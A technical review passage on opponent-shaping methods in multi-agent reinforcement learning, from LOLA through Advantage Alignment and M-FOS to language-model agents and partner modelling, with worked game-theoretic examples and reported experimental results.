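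In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played Tit-for-Tat with 81 per cent probability. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17.

Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learners. A LOLA agent scored −1.28 against a naive learner, which scored −1.54. Two naive learners scored −1.99 each, and two LOLA agents scored −1.04 each. An agent therefore does better with LOLA whether its partner is naive or also uses LOLA, and in this game a naive learner also gains when a LOLA agent shapes its learning. A "second-order" agent, which assumes that the other is a LOLA agent, scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent. This was worse than LOLA scored against itself, so looking one level further brought no gain. The experiment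 covers only learners that follow gradients, and Foerster and colleagues expect that a more thorough search could find ways to exploit LOLA.

LOLA also helped in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Naive learners never settled, and adopted nearly deterministic strategies that their opponents could exploit. LOLA agents played the equilibrium with 98.8 per cent probability. This may be because departing from it brings an immediate gain but lets the other agent exploit the departure in its next learning step.

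The prisoner's dilemma runs produce a policy that is less sophisticated than the method used to train it. The finished policy consists of five probabilities, and an agent that follows it reacts to the last round without predicting anyone's learning. Only the update rule takes the other agent's learning into account, and it operates only during training. An observer who examined only the finished agent would find Tit-for-Tat, which a programmer could have written in one line.

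### Estimating the other agent's parameters

To compute its update, a LOLA agent needs θ₂, which it could hardly obtain from a real adversary. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested a variant that estimates θ₂ from behaviour. The agent looks for the parameters under which the other's observed actions are most probable:

estimate of θ₂ = the value that maximises Σ log π(observed action | state)

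It then uses the estimate in place of the true value, and continually refits the estimate to the most recent data because the other agent keeps learning.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tests LOLA agents on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gains a point for picking up any coin and loses two when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. If both agents take every coin they can reach, as naive learners did, each averages zero points. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. Those that had to estimate the other's parameters did so about 60 per cent of the time, and their learning was less stable.

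Inferring another agent's network weights from its behaviour is difficult partly because different weights can produce the same actions, as when the units in a layer are reordered. Even with an estimate of the weights, the agent has to know the other's rewards, and it still assumes that the other is a naive learner with a particular step size.

### Two LOLA riders on a tandem

When both agents shape, the assumption of a naive opponent is false. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game in which this leaves both worse off. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and press their pedals with force *x* and *y*, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The tandem moves smoothly if the forces roughly cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Each tries to minimise a loss, which is a return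 with the sign reversed:

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

Write *s* for the total, x + y. The mean of the two losses is then s² − s. For a naive rider, the derivative of the loss with respect to its own force is 2s − 2, which is zero when *s* is 1. Naive riders settle there, at a mean loss of 0. (The mean would be lowest, at −0.25, if *s* were one half, but at that point each rider could lower its own loss by pressing harder.)

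Now let each rider differentiate through the other's full naive step, with a step size of 0.1. Rider 1 expects rider 2 to change *y* by −0.1 × (2s − 2), or 0.2 − 0.2s. After that the total would be 0.8s + 0.2, so rider 1 minimises

(0.8s + 0.2)² − 2x

The derivative with respect to *x* is 1.6 × (0.8*s* + 0.2) − 2. It is zero when 0.8*s* + 0.2 = 1.25, so *s* = 1.3125. The same holds for rider 2. The mean loss at this point is 1.3125² − 1.3125, or about 0.41.

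Both riders end up worse off because they look ahead. Each expects the other to ease off by 0.2 for every extra unit of force it applies, so it underestimates the loss from pressing harder. Even when their forces have stopped changing, each expects the other to ease off by 0.0625 at the next step, and neither ever does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

The exact numbers depend on the approximation. With Foerster and colleagues' update, which omits the middle term, the riders settle at a total of 1.25 and a mean loss of 0.3125. Letcher and colleagues restored that term but kept the first-order approximation, which gives a total of 4/3 and a mean loss of 4/9. Their 300 simulation runs at the same step size also averaged a loss of 4/9.

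Arrogance does benefit a rider if the other rider is not arrogant. If rider 1 looks ahead as above and rider 2 is naive, the total settles near 1.12, but the individual forces keep changing, with *x* rising by about 0.024 at each step and *y* falling by the same amount. Rider 1's loss falls without limit, while rider 2's rises without limit. Being shaped harms the naive learner here, whereas it helped in the prisoner's dilemma.

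### Stable opponent shaping

Letcher and colleagues traced the failure to the shaping term. LOLA's calculation assumes that agent 2's next step already responds to the change agent 1 is about to make, but agent 2 cannot see that change until the step after. If agent 1 still predicts agent 2's step but treats the prediction as a fixed number, the shaping term disappears and only the correction for agent 2's new position remains. Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser had published this rule in 2010, and Letcher and colleagues named it LookAhead. Under LookAhead, the tandem riders end up where naive learning puts them, because the predicted step is zero when their total is 1. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation there required an agent to steer the other's learning as well as anticipate it.

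*Stable opponent shaping*, or SOS, multiplies the shaping term by a factor *p* between 0 and 1, which it recomputes at every step. If the full shaping term would pull the agents against the LookAhead direction, SOS reduces *p* until the combined step has a positive component in that direction. If all the naive gradients are small, which happens near a resting point of naive learning, SOS caps *p* at the squared length of the combined gradient, so that shaping fades out as the agents approach that point.

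These two rules let Letcher and colleagues prove that SOS converges to a *stable fixed point* if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. A stable fixed point is the counterpart of a local minimum for several agents with separate losses. At such a point, every naive gradient is zero and the curvature of the losses does not push the agents away. In the tandem game, SOS brought the average loss back to 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, its policies and scores were almost identical to LOLA's.

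That makes SOS better for a pair of agents that both use it, but either agent could do better by switching to LOLA. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports that a LOLA learner exploits an SOS learner in the tandem game. So two people who each pick an algorithm for their agent face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both picked SOS, but each does better by picking LOLA, whatever the other picks.

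### Consistency between two shapers

Letcher and colleagues had also suggested another explanation, that LOLA agents fail because each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tested this by building agents that are right about each other.

One could try adding levels, so that a second-order agent assumes a LOLA opponent, a third-order agent assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. If the resulting updates approach a limit, two agents that use the limit predict each other correctly. But the updates may not approach a limit. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, when the total force is 1, a naive rider would change nothing, while a LOLA rider raises its force by 4, a second-order rider by 12 and a third-order rider by 28.

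COLA, for "consistent LOLA", avoids the regress by solving for the end result directly. It looks for two update functions, *f*₁ and *f*₂, each of which is the best response to the other in LOLA's sense:

f₁(x, y) = −α ∇₁ L₁(x, y + f₂(x, y))

f₂(x, y) = −α ∇₂ L₂(x + f₁(x, y), y)

Here α is the step size. Willi and colleagues represent the two functions with neural networks and train them on randomly chosen values of *x* and *y* to make the two sides of each equation equal.

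The equations for the tandem game can be solved by hand. At a step size of 0.1, the higher orders of LOLA approach a solution where the riders' total force is about 1.171 and their mean loss is 0.2, about half the loss of two LOLA riders. Each rider now correctly predicts that the other will stay where it is. But each also knows that if it pressed harder, the other would ease off by about 0.146 for every extra unit of force, so it still has a reason to press harder than a naive rider would. Willi and colleagues prove that, whatever the step size, no consistent pair of linear update functions in this game preserves more than one of the stable fixed points. Correcting the agents' false beliefs about each other reduces the damage but does not remove its cause. They describe this remaining problem as an open one for opponent shaping.

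Consistency did help with large steps. The step size in these methods is an assumption about how fast the other agent learns, and the results depend heavily on it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes to split ten dollars either five-five or eight-two, and the other can reject the unfair split, leaving both with nothing. Every method ended in the unfair split when the assumed step was small, and only COLA reliably reached the fair split when it was large. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the methods compared defected with a small assumed step, while COLA with a large one learned a noisy version of Tit-for-Tat and came close to the best total score.

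### Policies that act alike but learn differently

Suppose one program computes its probability of cooperating from a number θ. Another stores half that number and doubles it before use, so the two behave identically. But after one small gradient step at the same learning rate, the second program's behaviour changes about four times as much, because the doubling affects both the gradient and the use of the updated number. A LOLA agent would have to predict different updates for the two programs, although nobody could tell them apart by watching their behaviour before the step.

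Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, showed that the way a policy is parameterised can affect whether agents cooperate. In the setting where LOLA finds Tit-for-Tat, each agent has five parameters, and they replaced these with fixed combinations of them. The agents could still represent all the same policies, but LOLA no longer found Tit-for-Tat in any of 20 runs. It also often failed when a neural network computed the five probabilities of cooperating, particularly if the rewards for cooperating were low.

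Their method, POLA, measures the size of a step by how much behaviour changes. Agent 1 looks for a new policy that minimises

(its loss after agent 2's response) + β × (the distance between its new and old policies)

and it assumes that agent 2 responds by solving a problem of the same form. The distance compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Parameters do not appear in either problem except through the policies they produce, so agents that behave alike make updates that behave alike, provided that each problem has a single solution. LOLA turns out to be a rough approximation to this, with straight-line estimates of the losses and a distance between parameters in place of the distance between policies.

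The problems usually can't be solved exactly, so Zhao and colleagues approximate the solution with repeated gradient steps. With this approximation, agents learned Tit-for-Tat both with neural networks and with tables of probabilities, and in most runs with the recombined parameters. In a harder version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which agents remembered the whole history of play, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and defected against a program that always defects, whereas LOLA agents often learned to defect throughout.

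POLA's largest practical gain is that it works when agents cannot read each other's parameters. An agent can instead fit a network of any design to the other's actions, as long as the network reproduces the observed behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with such models behaved much like agents with direct access to the parameters, and in the Coin Game they cooperated only slightly less. Each update requires many simulated games, so the method takes a lot of computation.

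### Shaping without simulating an update

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, drop the simulated learning step. They assume that the other agent is more likely to choose actions from which it expects a higher return. Agent 2 takes action *b* in state *s* with a probability proportional to exp(Q₂(s, b)), where Q₂(s, b) is the return it can expect after taking that action. If it expects a return of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, it cooperates with a probability of 0.27. If agent 1 starts to retaliate, so that agent 2 expects a return of only 1 from defecting, the probability that agent 2 cooperates rises to 0.5.

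Agent 1 can estimate Q₂ by adding up the rewards that agent 2 collected in the games they have played, and it can calculate how a change in its own policy would alter those rewards. Its update has the usual term for its own actions and an extra term for its influence on agent 2's actions. The assumption is only that agent 2's behaviour will follow its returns, and it doesn't specify how agent 2 learns or how fast.

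In the Coin Game, agents trained with LOQA averaged a reward of 0.30 per step against each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperate. Against an agent that always defects, they averaged −0.05, slightly worse than POLA's −0.03. Training took two hours on one graphics processor, compared with eight for POLA.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify this further. The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the return an agent expects after it and the return it expects on average in that state. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment uses a modified figure:

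agent 1's advantage now + βγ × (sum of agent 1's past advantages) × (agent 2's advantage now)

The past advantages are discounted by γ, and β measures how closely agent 2's choices follow its expected returns. In an example where βγ is 1, a cooperative act hurts agent 1 (an advantage of −0.3) and helps agent 2 (an advantage of 1). If the game has gone well for agent 1 so far, with past advantages adding up to 0.5, the modified advantage is 0.2 and the act becomes more likely. If they add up to −0.5, the modified advantage is −0.8 and the act becomes less likely. Agent 1 therefore learns to reciprocate both help and harm.

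Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term is the same as theirs except for a scaling factor, and that LOLA's has a similar form under an additional assumption about how the other agent's policy is parameterised. They also prove that their shaping term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Their agents learned something close to Tit-for-Tat in the prisoner's dilemma with full memory and performed about as well as LOQA's in the Coin Game.

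This simplification is perhaps the most informative result in the series about what a learner has to represent. An Advantage Alignment agent estimates what is good for itself and what is good for the other agent, then multiplies these estimates, without predicting the other's next update. That was enough to produce the reciprocity that LOLA obtained by differentiating through a simulated learning step. So an agent's success in steering another's learning does not show that it is modelling that learning.

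### What each method requires

Successive methods in this series need less information about the other agent's internals, but they all need its rewards. For example, Duque and colleagues tested their method in the Negotiation Game, where two agents divide a set of items. In the original version, each agent knows only its own valuation of the items. Duque and colleagues made the valuations public because their method trains on the other agent's returns, which would otherwise have given it an unfair advantage over ordinary learners.

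A student in a generated maze normally can't observe its generator's reward or parameters, so it could not run any of these updates without modification. A generator could more easily anticipate the student's update, because whoever runs the training has access to the student's weights and rewards. Access to the other agent's rewards and parameters is also required only for shaping that a programmer builds in, and an agent that learns to shape from repeated interaction might not need it.

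| Method | Other agent's parameters | Its learning rule | Its step size | Its rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Read directly | Assumed: one naive gradient step | Assumed | Needed |
| LOLA with an opponent model | Estimated from its actions | Assumed: one naive gradient step | Assumed | Needed |
| SOS | Read directly | Assumed: one naive gradient step | Assumed | Needed |
| COLA | Read directly | Assumed: the matching consistent update | Assumed | Needed |
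| POLA | Not needed as such; a model that reproduces its behaviour is enough | Assumed: lowers its loss while staying close to its old policy | Replaced by an assumed penalty on changes in behaviour | Needed |
| LOQA | Not needed | No update simulated; assumes that actions follow expected returns | Not needed | Needed, to estimate its expected returns |
| Advantage Alignment | Not needed | No update simulated; assumes that it maximises its return and that actions follow expected returns | Not needed, but β must be set | Needed, to estimate its advantages |

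## Can awareness of others' learning arise without being built in?

The shopkeeper who gives in to every haggler could find out what this teaches customers without a theory of how they learn. He could try a different way of bargaining with the same customers each month and compare monthly takings instead of individual sales. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) trains agents on this principle. Its method, M-FOS, has no equation for how the other agent learns. That learning affects the M-FOS agent's own reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward.

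### A trial in which the partner learns

The procedure is easiest to follow in Shaper, a simplified successor to M-FOS that Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. One trial goes as follows:

1. A new partner joins, and the shaping agent starts with an empty memory.
2. The two agents play one episode.
3. The partner updates its weights to increase its own return, as a naive learner does. The shaping agent's weights stay fixed, but it keeps its memory.
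4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of episodes.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the shaping agent's weights to increase its total reward over the whole trial.

A LOLA agent has to differentiate through its partner's update. Here the partner's learning is simply part of the environment. The probability of a particular trial is a long product. Some of its factors are the probabilities of the shaping agent's own actions, π(action | memory), which depend on its weights θ. The other factors describe how the game responds, how the partner acts and how the partner's weights change. Given what has happened so far, none of these depends on θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes every term except the agent's own. This leaves the standard policy-gradient formula:

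gradient of the expected total = average over trials of [total reward × Σ ∇ log π(action | memory)]

The partner's learning rule affects the total reward, but the agent can compute the gradient without knowing the rule. Lu and colleagues also trained agents with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered policies instead of computing a gradient.

The method also requires a long horizon. Suppose that hard bargaining loses 5 points in each of the first two episodes and gains 10 in each of the next eight. The agent gains 70 points over the trial, but if it were rewarded only for the current episode, it would learn not to bargain hard at the start. The agent also needs memory, or some other view of the partner's current policy, because its own weights don't change during the trial and so can't track what the partner has learned. It needs new partners too, since a partner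 whose policy has stabilised has little learning left to influence. These partners must follow the same learning rule from trial to trial. Otherwise, as Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, the task no longer reduces to a single-agent problem.

A student in a generated maze would be in the shaping agent's position only if its memory and return both spanned several levels. Even then, learning by trial and error over whole trials takes a lot of data. Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derived an exponential sample requirement for a version of M-FOS in *Analyzing the Sample Complexity of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*.

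### How well it works

Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each player scores −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The opponent made 100 updates in each trial. The M-FOS agent could see both players' policies, so it needed no memory, and it chose a new policy for itself before each episode. It averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. A LOLA agent averaged −1.30 against the same kind of opponent.

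The naive learner would have scored at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS pushed the learner's score below that by playing Tit-for-Tat until the learner cooperated, then alternating between defection and a policy that returned only some of the learner's cooperation. The naive learner took one gradient step per episode, so it was always adjusting to a policy that M-FOS was about to drop.

M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 against LOLA's −2.09, but only when trained with the genetic algorithm. When Lu and colleagues trained it with a standard policy-gradient algorithm, both agents scored about −1. Whether M-FOS could exploit a more sophisticated learner therefore depended on how thoroughly the training searched.

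In studying memory, Khan and colleagues distinguish *history*, what has happened in the current episode, from *context*, what happened in earlier episodes of the trial. An agent needs history to play Tit-for-Tat, while context shows how its partner has been changing. Shaper has both because it is a single recurrent network that keeps its internal state until the trial ends. In matching pennies with episodes of only two rounds, Shaper won 0.5 points per round from a naive learner. When the researchers erased its memory between episodes, it won nothing. With episodes of 100 rounds, erasing the memory made no difference, since one episode was long enough to reveal the partner's current policy.

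In another test, Shaper's partner in the prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes, which had not happened in training. The best response is to stop trying to influence the partner's future behaviour and exploit its present policy. Shaper did this and averaged −0.8, while a version without context averaged −1.25. This is fairly good evidence that Shaper's behaviour depends on whether its partner is still learning. But Shaper may not represent learning itself, because an agent that defects more whenever its partner fails to retaliate would make much the same switch.

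Shaping can also work through the partner's surroundings. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact, and the mix they hold determines how they play. Shaper began each trial by collecting almost all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. This left its partner with "cooperate" coins, and the partner earned some reward with them and learned to collect more of them. Shaper averaged 22.4 points per episode and its partner 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners. A task generator can influence its student only in a similar way, because it acts on the student entirely through the levels.

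Scores in the Coin Game, a common test for these methods, are harder to interpret. An agent without memory scored about as well as Shaper, because the positions of agents and coins often show which agent just took which coin. Khan and colleagues also found that a trained agent could stop a new partner from learning anything by reaching every coin first. It could then score highly without teaching its partner to cooperate.

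### Why two extortioners may end up cooperating

Lu and colleagues found that two M-FOS agents, although trained to exploit learners, ended up playing something close to Tit-for-Tat with each other and averaged −1.01, almost the score for full cooperation. The researchers first trained the agents against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. Meulemans and colleagues explain why this schedule worked.

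Their explanation starts from *extortion*, a class of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. Add two points to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual defection scores 0, mutual cooperation 1, a lone defector 2 and a lone cooperator −1. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.8 after its partner has cooperated and always defects after its partner has defected. The long-run averages against two simple partners are:

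- Partner always cooperates: the partner gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the agent gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2.
- Partner always defects: both get 0.

The partner gains by cooperating, although the agent gains twice as much. A naive learner compares only its own returns, so it moves towards cooperation despite the unequal split.

When two of these extortioners play each other, each fails to return a fifth of the other's cooperative moves and never forgives a defection, so cooperation soon dies out and both average 0. But either could raise its own average to 0.6 by always cooperating, so each pushes the other to cooperate more. This shows only the initial direction of learning. It doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach stable cooperation, since an agent that becomes too forgiving can be exploited.

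In experiments, Meulemans and colleagues first trained learning-aware agents against naive learners, using exact gradients. The agents learned extortion even when they started out always defecting. When two of them then trained against each other, their policies became cooperative. Agents also learned to cooperate in a mixed group, where each trained against both naive and learning-aware partners. In a group of only learning-aware agents, however, mutual defection persisted. Learning-aware agents do not update their weights during a trial, so none of them could observe another agent learning or discover that its own behaviour affected what others learned.

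So the short-sighted agents made cooperation possible among the far-sighted ones. Meulemans and colleagues argue that LOLA succeeds for a similar reason. When a LOLA agent simulates a few of its partner's learning steps, the simulated partner learns naively but still resembles a real LOLA agent. With many steps, the resemblance disappears, and two LOLA agents try to extort each other and do badly.

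The result also held for recurrent networks that had to infer from play alone what kind of partner they faced, when they were trained with COALA-PG, the rule that Meulemans and colleagues derived. The same networks all ended up defecting when trained with M-FOS's rule. When a partner learns from a batch of many games at once, any single action has only a small effect on its next update. COALA-PG adds up these small effects across the batch, whereas M-FOS's rule gives too much weight to the current episode. The designer therefore still has to account for how the partner learns, even though the partner's learning rule has been removed from the equations.

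### Learning within an episode

These experiments still divide the agents into naive learners, which change their weights during a trial, and shapers, which do not. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this division. Its agents play single 100-round episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from the extortion example. Each agent faces another learning agent in half of its episodes and a fixed policy in the other half. The fixed policy has the same form as the LOLA agents' policies, with its five probabilities of cooperating drawn at random. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it has, so it must work this out from the moves.

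Weis and colleagues trained some agents with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of future reward, and others with a new method called *predictive policy improvement*, or PPI. A PPI agent has a recurrent network that learns to predict the whole sequence of observations, actions and rewards. The agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choices towards actions with higher predicted rewards. Before the agent played against any learner, the researchers trained its network on 200,000 games between random fixed policies.

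Across 10 runs with different random seeds, both kinds of agent converged to cooperation with other learners. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways:

- **Identity revealed.** At the start of each episode, the agent received a fixed opponent's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was a learner. The agents converged to mutual defection.
- **No fixed policies.** The agent trained only against another learner. Again, the agents converged to mutual defection.

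The first change is more informative because it removed only the need to infer who the opponents were and kept their variety. An agent that knows it faces a learner can settle on one way of playing against learners, so it may never develop adaptive behaviour that its opponent could influence. The second change is harder to interpret for PPI agents because the researchers also replaced the games used for pretraining with random moves. The A2C agents had no such pretraining and still defected.

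To find out how cooperation arose, Weis and colleagues reproduced it in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed policies. It learned to identify and adapt to its opponent within an episode, which is in-context learning. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, taking the larger share of the reward.

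An agent with frozen weights can still be shaped if it adapts through memory, because an opponent can choose its early moves to affect what the agent infers, and so how it plays in later rounds. Responding accurately to evidence makes the agent easier to shape if the opponent controls that evidence. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) makes the connection to LOLA mathematically explicit. Both methods differentiate through a rule for how the opponent's internal state changes, which is its weights in LOLA and its beliefs in the newer method.

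In the last stage, two agents that had both learned extortion trained against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during an episode, and weight updates then reinforced the change. In the mixed training, each agent is both a naive learner within an episode, where its memory adapts to the opponent, and a shaper over the course of training, where its weights adapt to how opponents respond.

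The staged version was less reliable with A2C. The agents initially moved towards cooperation, but with some random seeds they later returned to mutual defection. The A2C results matter because A2C is closer to how one would train an ordinary student. PPI agents are explicitly trained to predict their opponent's moves, so part of their opponent model is built in. The A2C agents had no such objective, but in the mixed training they still learned to treat different opponents differently.

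In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) use training to find the agent's learning rule as well. In their method, DUOS, a network takes the record of a match, which includes the opponent's moves but not its rewards or parameters, and outputs changes to the agent's policy. Training favours rules that give the agent a high return over a lifetime of 100 matches. The resulting rule behaved in ways consistent with shaping, and it had the best normalised average score in a tournament against established methods, some of which had access to their opponents' policies. However, when an agent trained against a copy of itself, both received credit for their average score. This directly rewards cooperation between copies, so their cooperation is weaker evidence than the cooperation of Weis and colleagues' agents, which each pursued only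 their own reward.

### Opponent shaping in language-model agents

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning drove language models away from reciprocating. The models might otherwise have done so without special training, since they have read a great deal about cooperation and bargaining and already adapt in context. The researchers trained several open models on two games about dividing items and on a prisoner's dilemma disguised by labelling the actions A and B. In every game, the models' rewards fell to the level of greedy play. Models trained with Advantage Alignment instead cooperated with each other and punished greedy partners, and a new agent trained against a fixed copy couldn't exploit it. The finished model receives only its own observations, but its training relied on a shaping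 term that the designers supplied.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) instead adapted the trial method. The agents were copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and each action was a single token, such as "C" or "D". A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The partner saw the previous round, and it updated its weights after every episode. The shaper also saw how many times each outcome had occurred so far in the trial, and it updated its weights only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round.

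| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with the shaper paid most for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In chicken, each player does best by going straight while the other swerves, and both do very badly if neither swerves. The shaper went straight while its opponent swerved every time. When two naive learners played, one also went straight while the other swerved, but which one went straight varied from run to run. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. The same method led to exploitation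 in chicken and mutual benefit in the stag hunt, depending on which outcome gave the shaper a higher payoff.

The first row needs explaining because the partner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while and then reduced it gradually. By the end, the partner may have been cooperating so consistently that it rarely tried defecting and therefore rarely learned that defection earned more. If so, the shaper was exploiting a weakness in how its partner explored. The result was the same when partners started with a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of cooperating. In a control experiment, giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode without the trial-long reward did not produce effective shaping.

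Almost all of these results come from two-player games with two moves, and the rest come from small grid worlds and simple negotiations. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested a single small model and list larger models, free conversation and games with less clear-cut incentives as open questions. Success against one kind of partner also doesn't ensure success against another. When Khan and colleagues paired Shaper with a trained M-FOS agent in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned a reward of 7.3 per episode, about a third of what it had earned against the naive learners it was trained on.

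## When do ordinary learners come to model another agent?

The A2C agents of Weis and colleagues learned only from their own reward, but still came to treat different opponents differently. This behaviour does not show what an agent stores about its opponent. To find that out, researchers have to look inside the trained network, and a few groups have done so with agents that had no separate opponent network and were not trained to make predictions.

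### Learning what another agent can see

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) adapts an experiment with chimpanzees. A low-ranking chimpanzee usually loses food to a dominant one, but there it got more when the dominant could not see some of the food. In the simulated version, the learner plays the low-ranking animal on a small grid. It earns 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant's field of view and loses 1,000 for eating food inside it. The learner has a recurrent memory because it loses sight of things as it turns.

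The best version ate the food in 93.38 per cent of the cases where it should have, and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of the cases where it should not have eaten it. A linear probe could also decode from the network whether the dominant saw the food. The probe's accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked near the memory, so the network apparently computed this from the positions and directions in its input.

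Only learners that both saw and moved relative to their own body did well, even though the body-centred view made it harder to judge whether the dominant agent saw the food. When Labash and colleagues trained networks directly on that judgement, those with a fixed map view passed 90 per cent accuracy after four rounds of training, while those with the body-centred view had reached only about 83 per cent after twenty. But the map view made walking harder, and an agent that learns from reward has to walk as well as judge.

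Labash and colleagues call the result "level 0" perspective taking, because their agents needed thousands of episodes of the same task, whereas children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training. A rule about positions and directions is also enough to solve the task without modelling the other agent, since the dominant agent never acts and the penalty comes from the reward function. A lamp that made any food in its beam poisonous would pose the same problem.

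### Cooks who learn how fast their partner is

In the cooperative video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and score together for each soup they deliver. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used this game to test whether an ordinary recurrent network would come to represent its partner. The network received reward for soups delivered, with some extra reward early in training for useful steps such as putting onions in the pot.

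Its partners combined two fixed networks, one for preparing ingredients and one for serving. The partners differed in how many time steps they waited between actions on each task. These waits were drawn from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. The learner always waited two steps. It could not see its partner's waits, but it had an extra action that set which task the partner worked on. A partner that waits one step when preparing and nine when serving should clearly prepare, and one with the opposite waits should serve.

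The researchers also trained three other agents for comparison. One had no memory, one had memory but always met the same partner, and one met the full range of partners but could not choose their tasks. This last agent's partner changed tasks halfway through, so the agent could still observe it doing both tasks.

The full learner delivered more soup with new partners than either the agent without memory or the agent trained with one partner. It was also better at giving partners the task they were faster at.

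To examine the agents' memories, Mon-Williams and colleagues ran each of the three agents with memory through 4,600 episodes, covering 46 partners and five kitchen layouts, with 20 random seeds for each combination. They trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at one task from the average state of the memory up to a given moment. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, but their accuracy then rose for all three agents. It rose most for the agent that had met many partners and could assign their tasks, less for the agent that had met only one, and least for the agent that could not influence its partners.

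Less information about partners' speed could be read from an agent that had met every kind of partner but could not direct them than from an agent that had met only one kind. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that influence over a partner creates the pressure to model it. But an agent that cannot assign tasks also has little reason to know who is good at what, so the comparison does not separate the effect of having influence from the effect of having a use for the information.

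According to the study's appendix, when the researchers made the learner faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, although it could still assign tasks. The faster learner could presumably do most of the work itself. The researchers give no figures, but the result suggests that influence over a partner does little to make a learner model it when the partner hardly affects the score.

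In another experiment, the partner changed halfway through an episode from one that was fast at preparing to one that was fast at serving. Soup production later recovered in all three layouts tested, and the learner moved its partner from preparing to serving. The learner's memory also came to resemble its memory from episodes in which the partner had been fast at serving throughout, so it evidently tracked the current partner.

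The last experiment used "blind" learners, which observed only the square they stood on, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners differed in how often they moved at random and only prepared ingredients, so there were no tasks to assign. When tested with six new partners in each of five layouts, blind learners trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode. Learners trained with a single partner averaged 5.8, and learners without memory 1.08.

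The informative comparison is between 9.43 and 5.8, because both kinds of learner had memory. A blind learner without memory can hardly keep track of where it is going or what is in the pot, so its low score may have nothing to do with its partner. These are scores, not probe results, so they show that varied training helped the learners cope with new partners but not what the learners remembered about those partners.

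Two choices in the method probably make the main results look cleaner. The researchers trained each agent five times per layout and kept the run with the highest return. They also tested their probes on new episodes with the same partners, so the probes did not have to generalise to new speeds.

Speed is also a simple trait to represent. All the partners wanted soup and none of them learned, so the experiments did not test whether the learner could represent a different goal, a false belief or a change of policy. They do show that a learner can store a lasting trait of another agent without a dedicated network or a prediction objective.

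### What a probe can and cannot show

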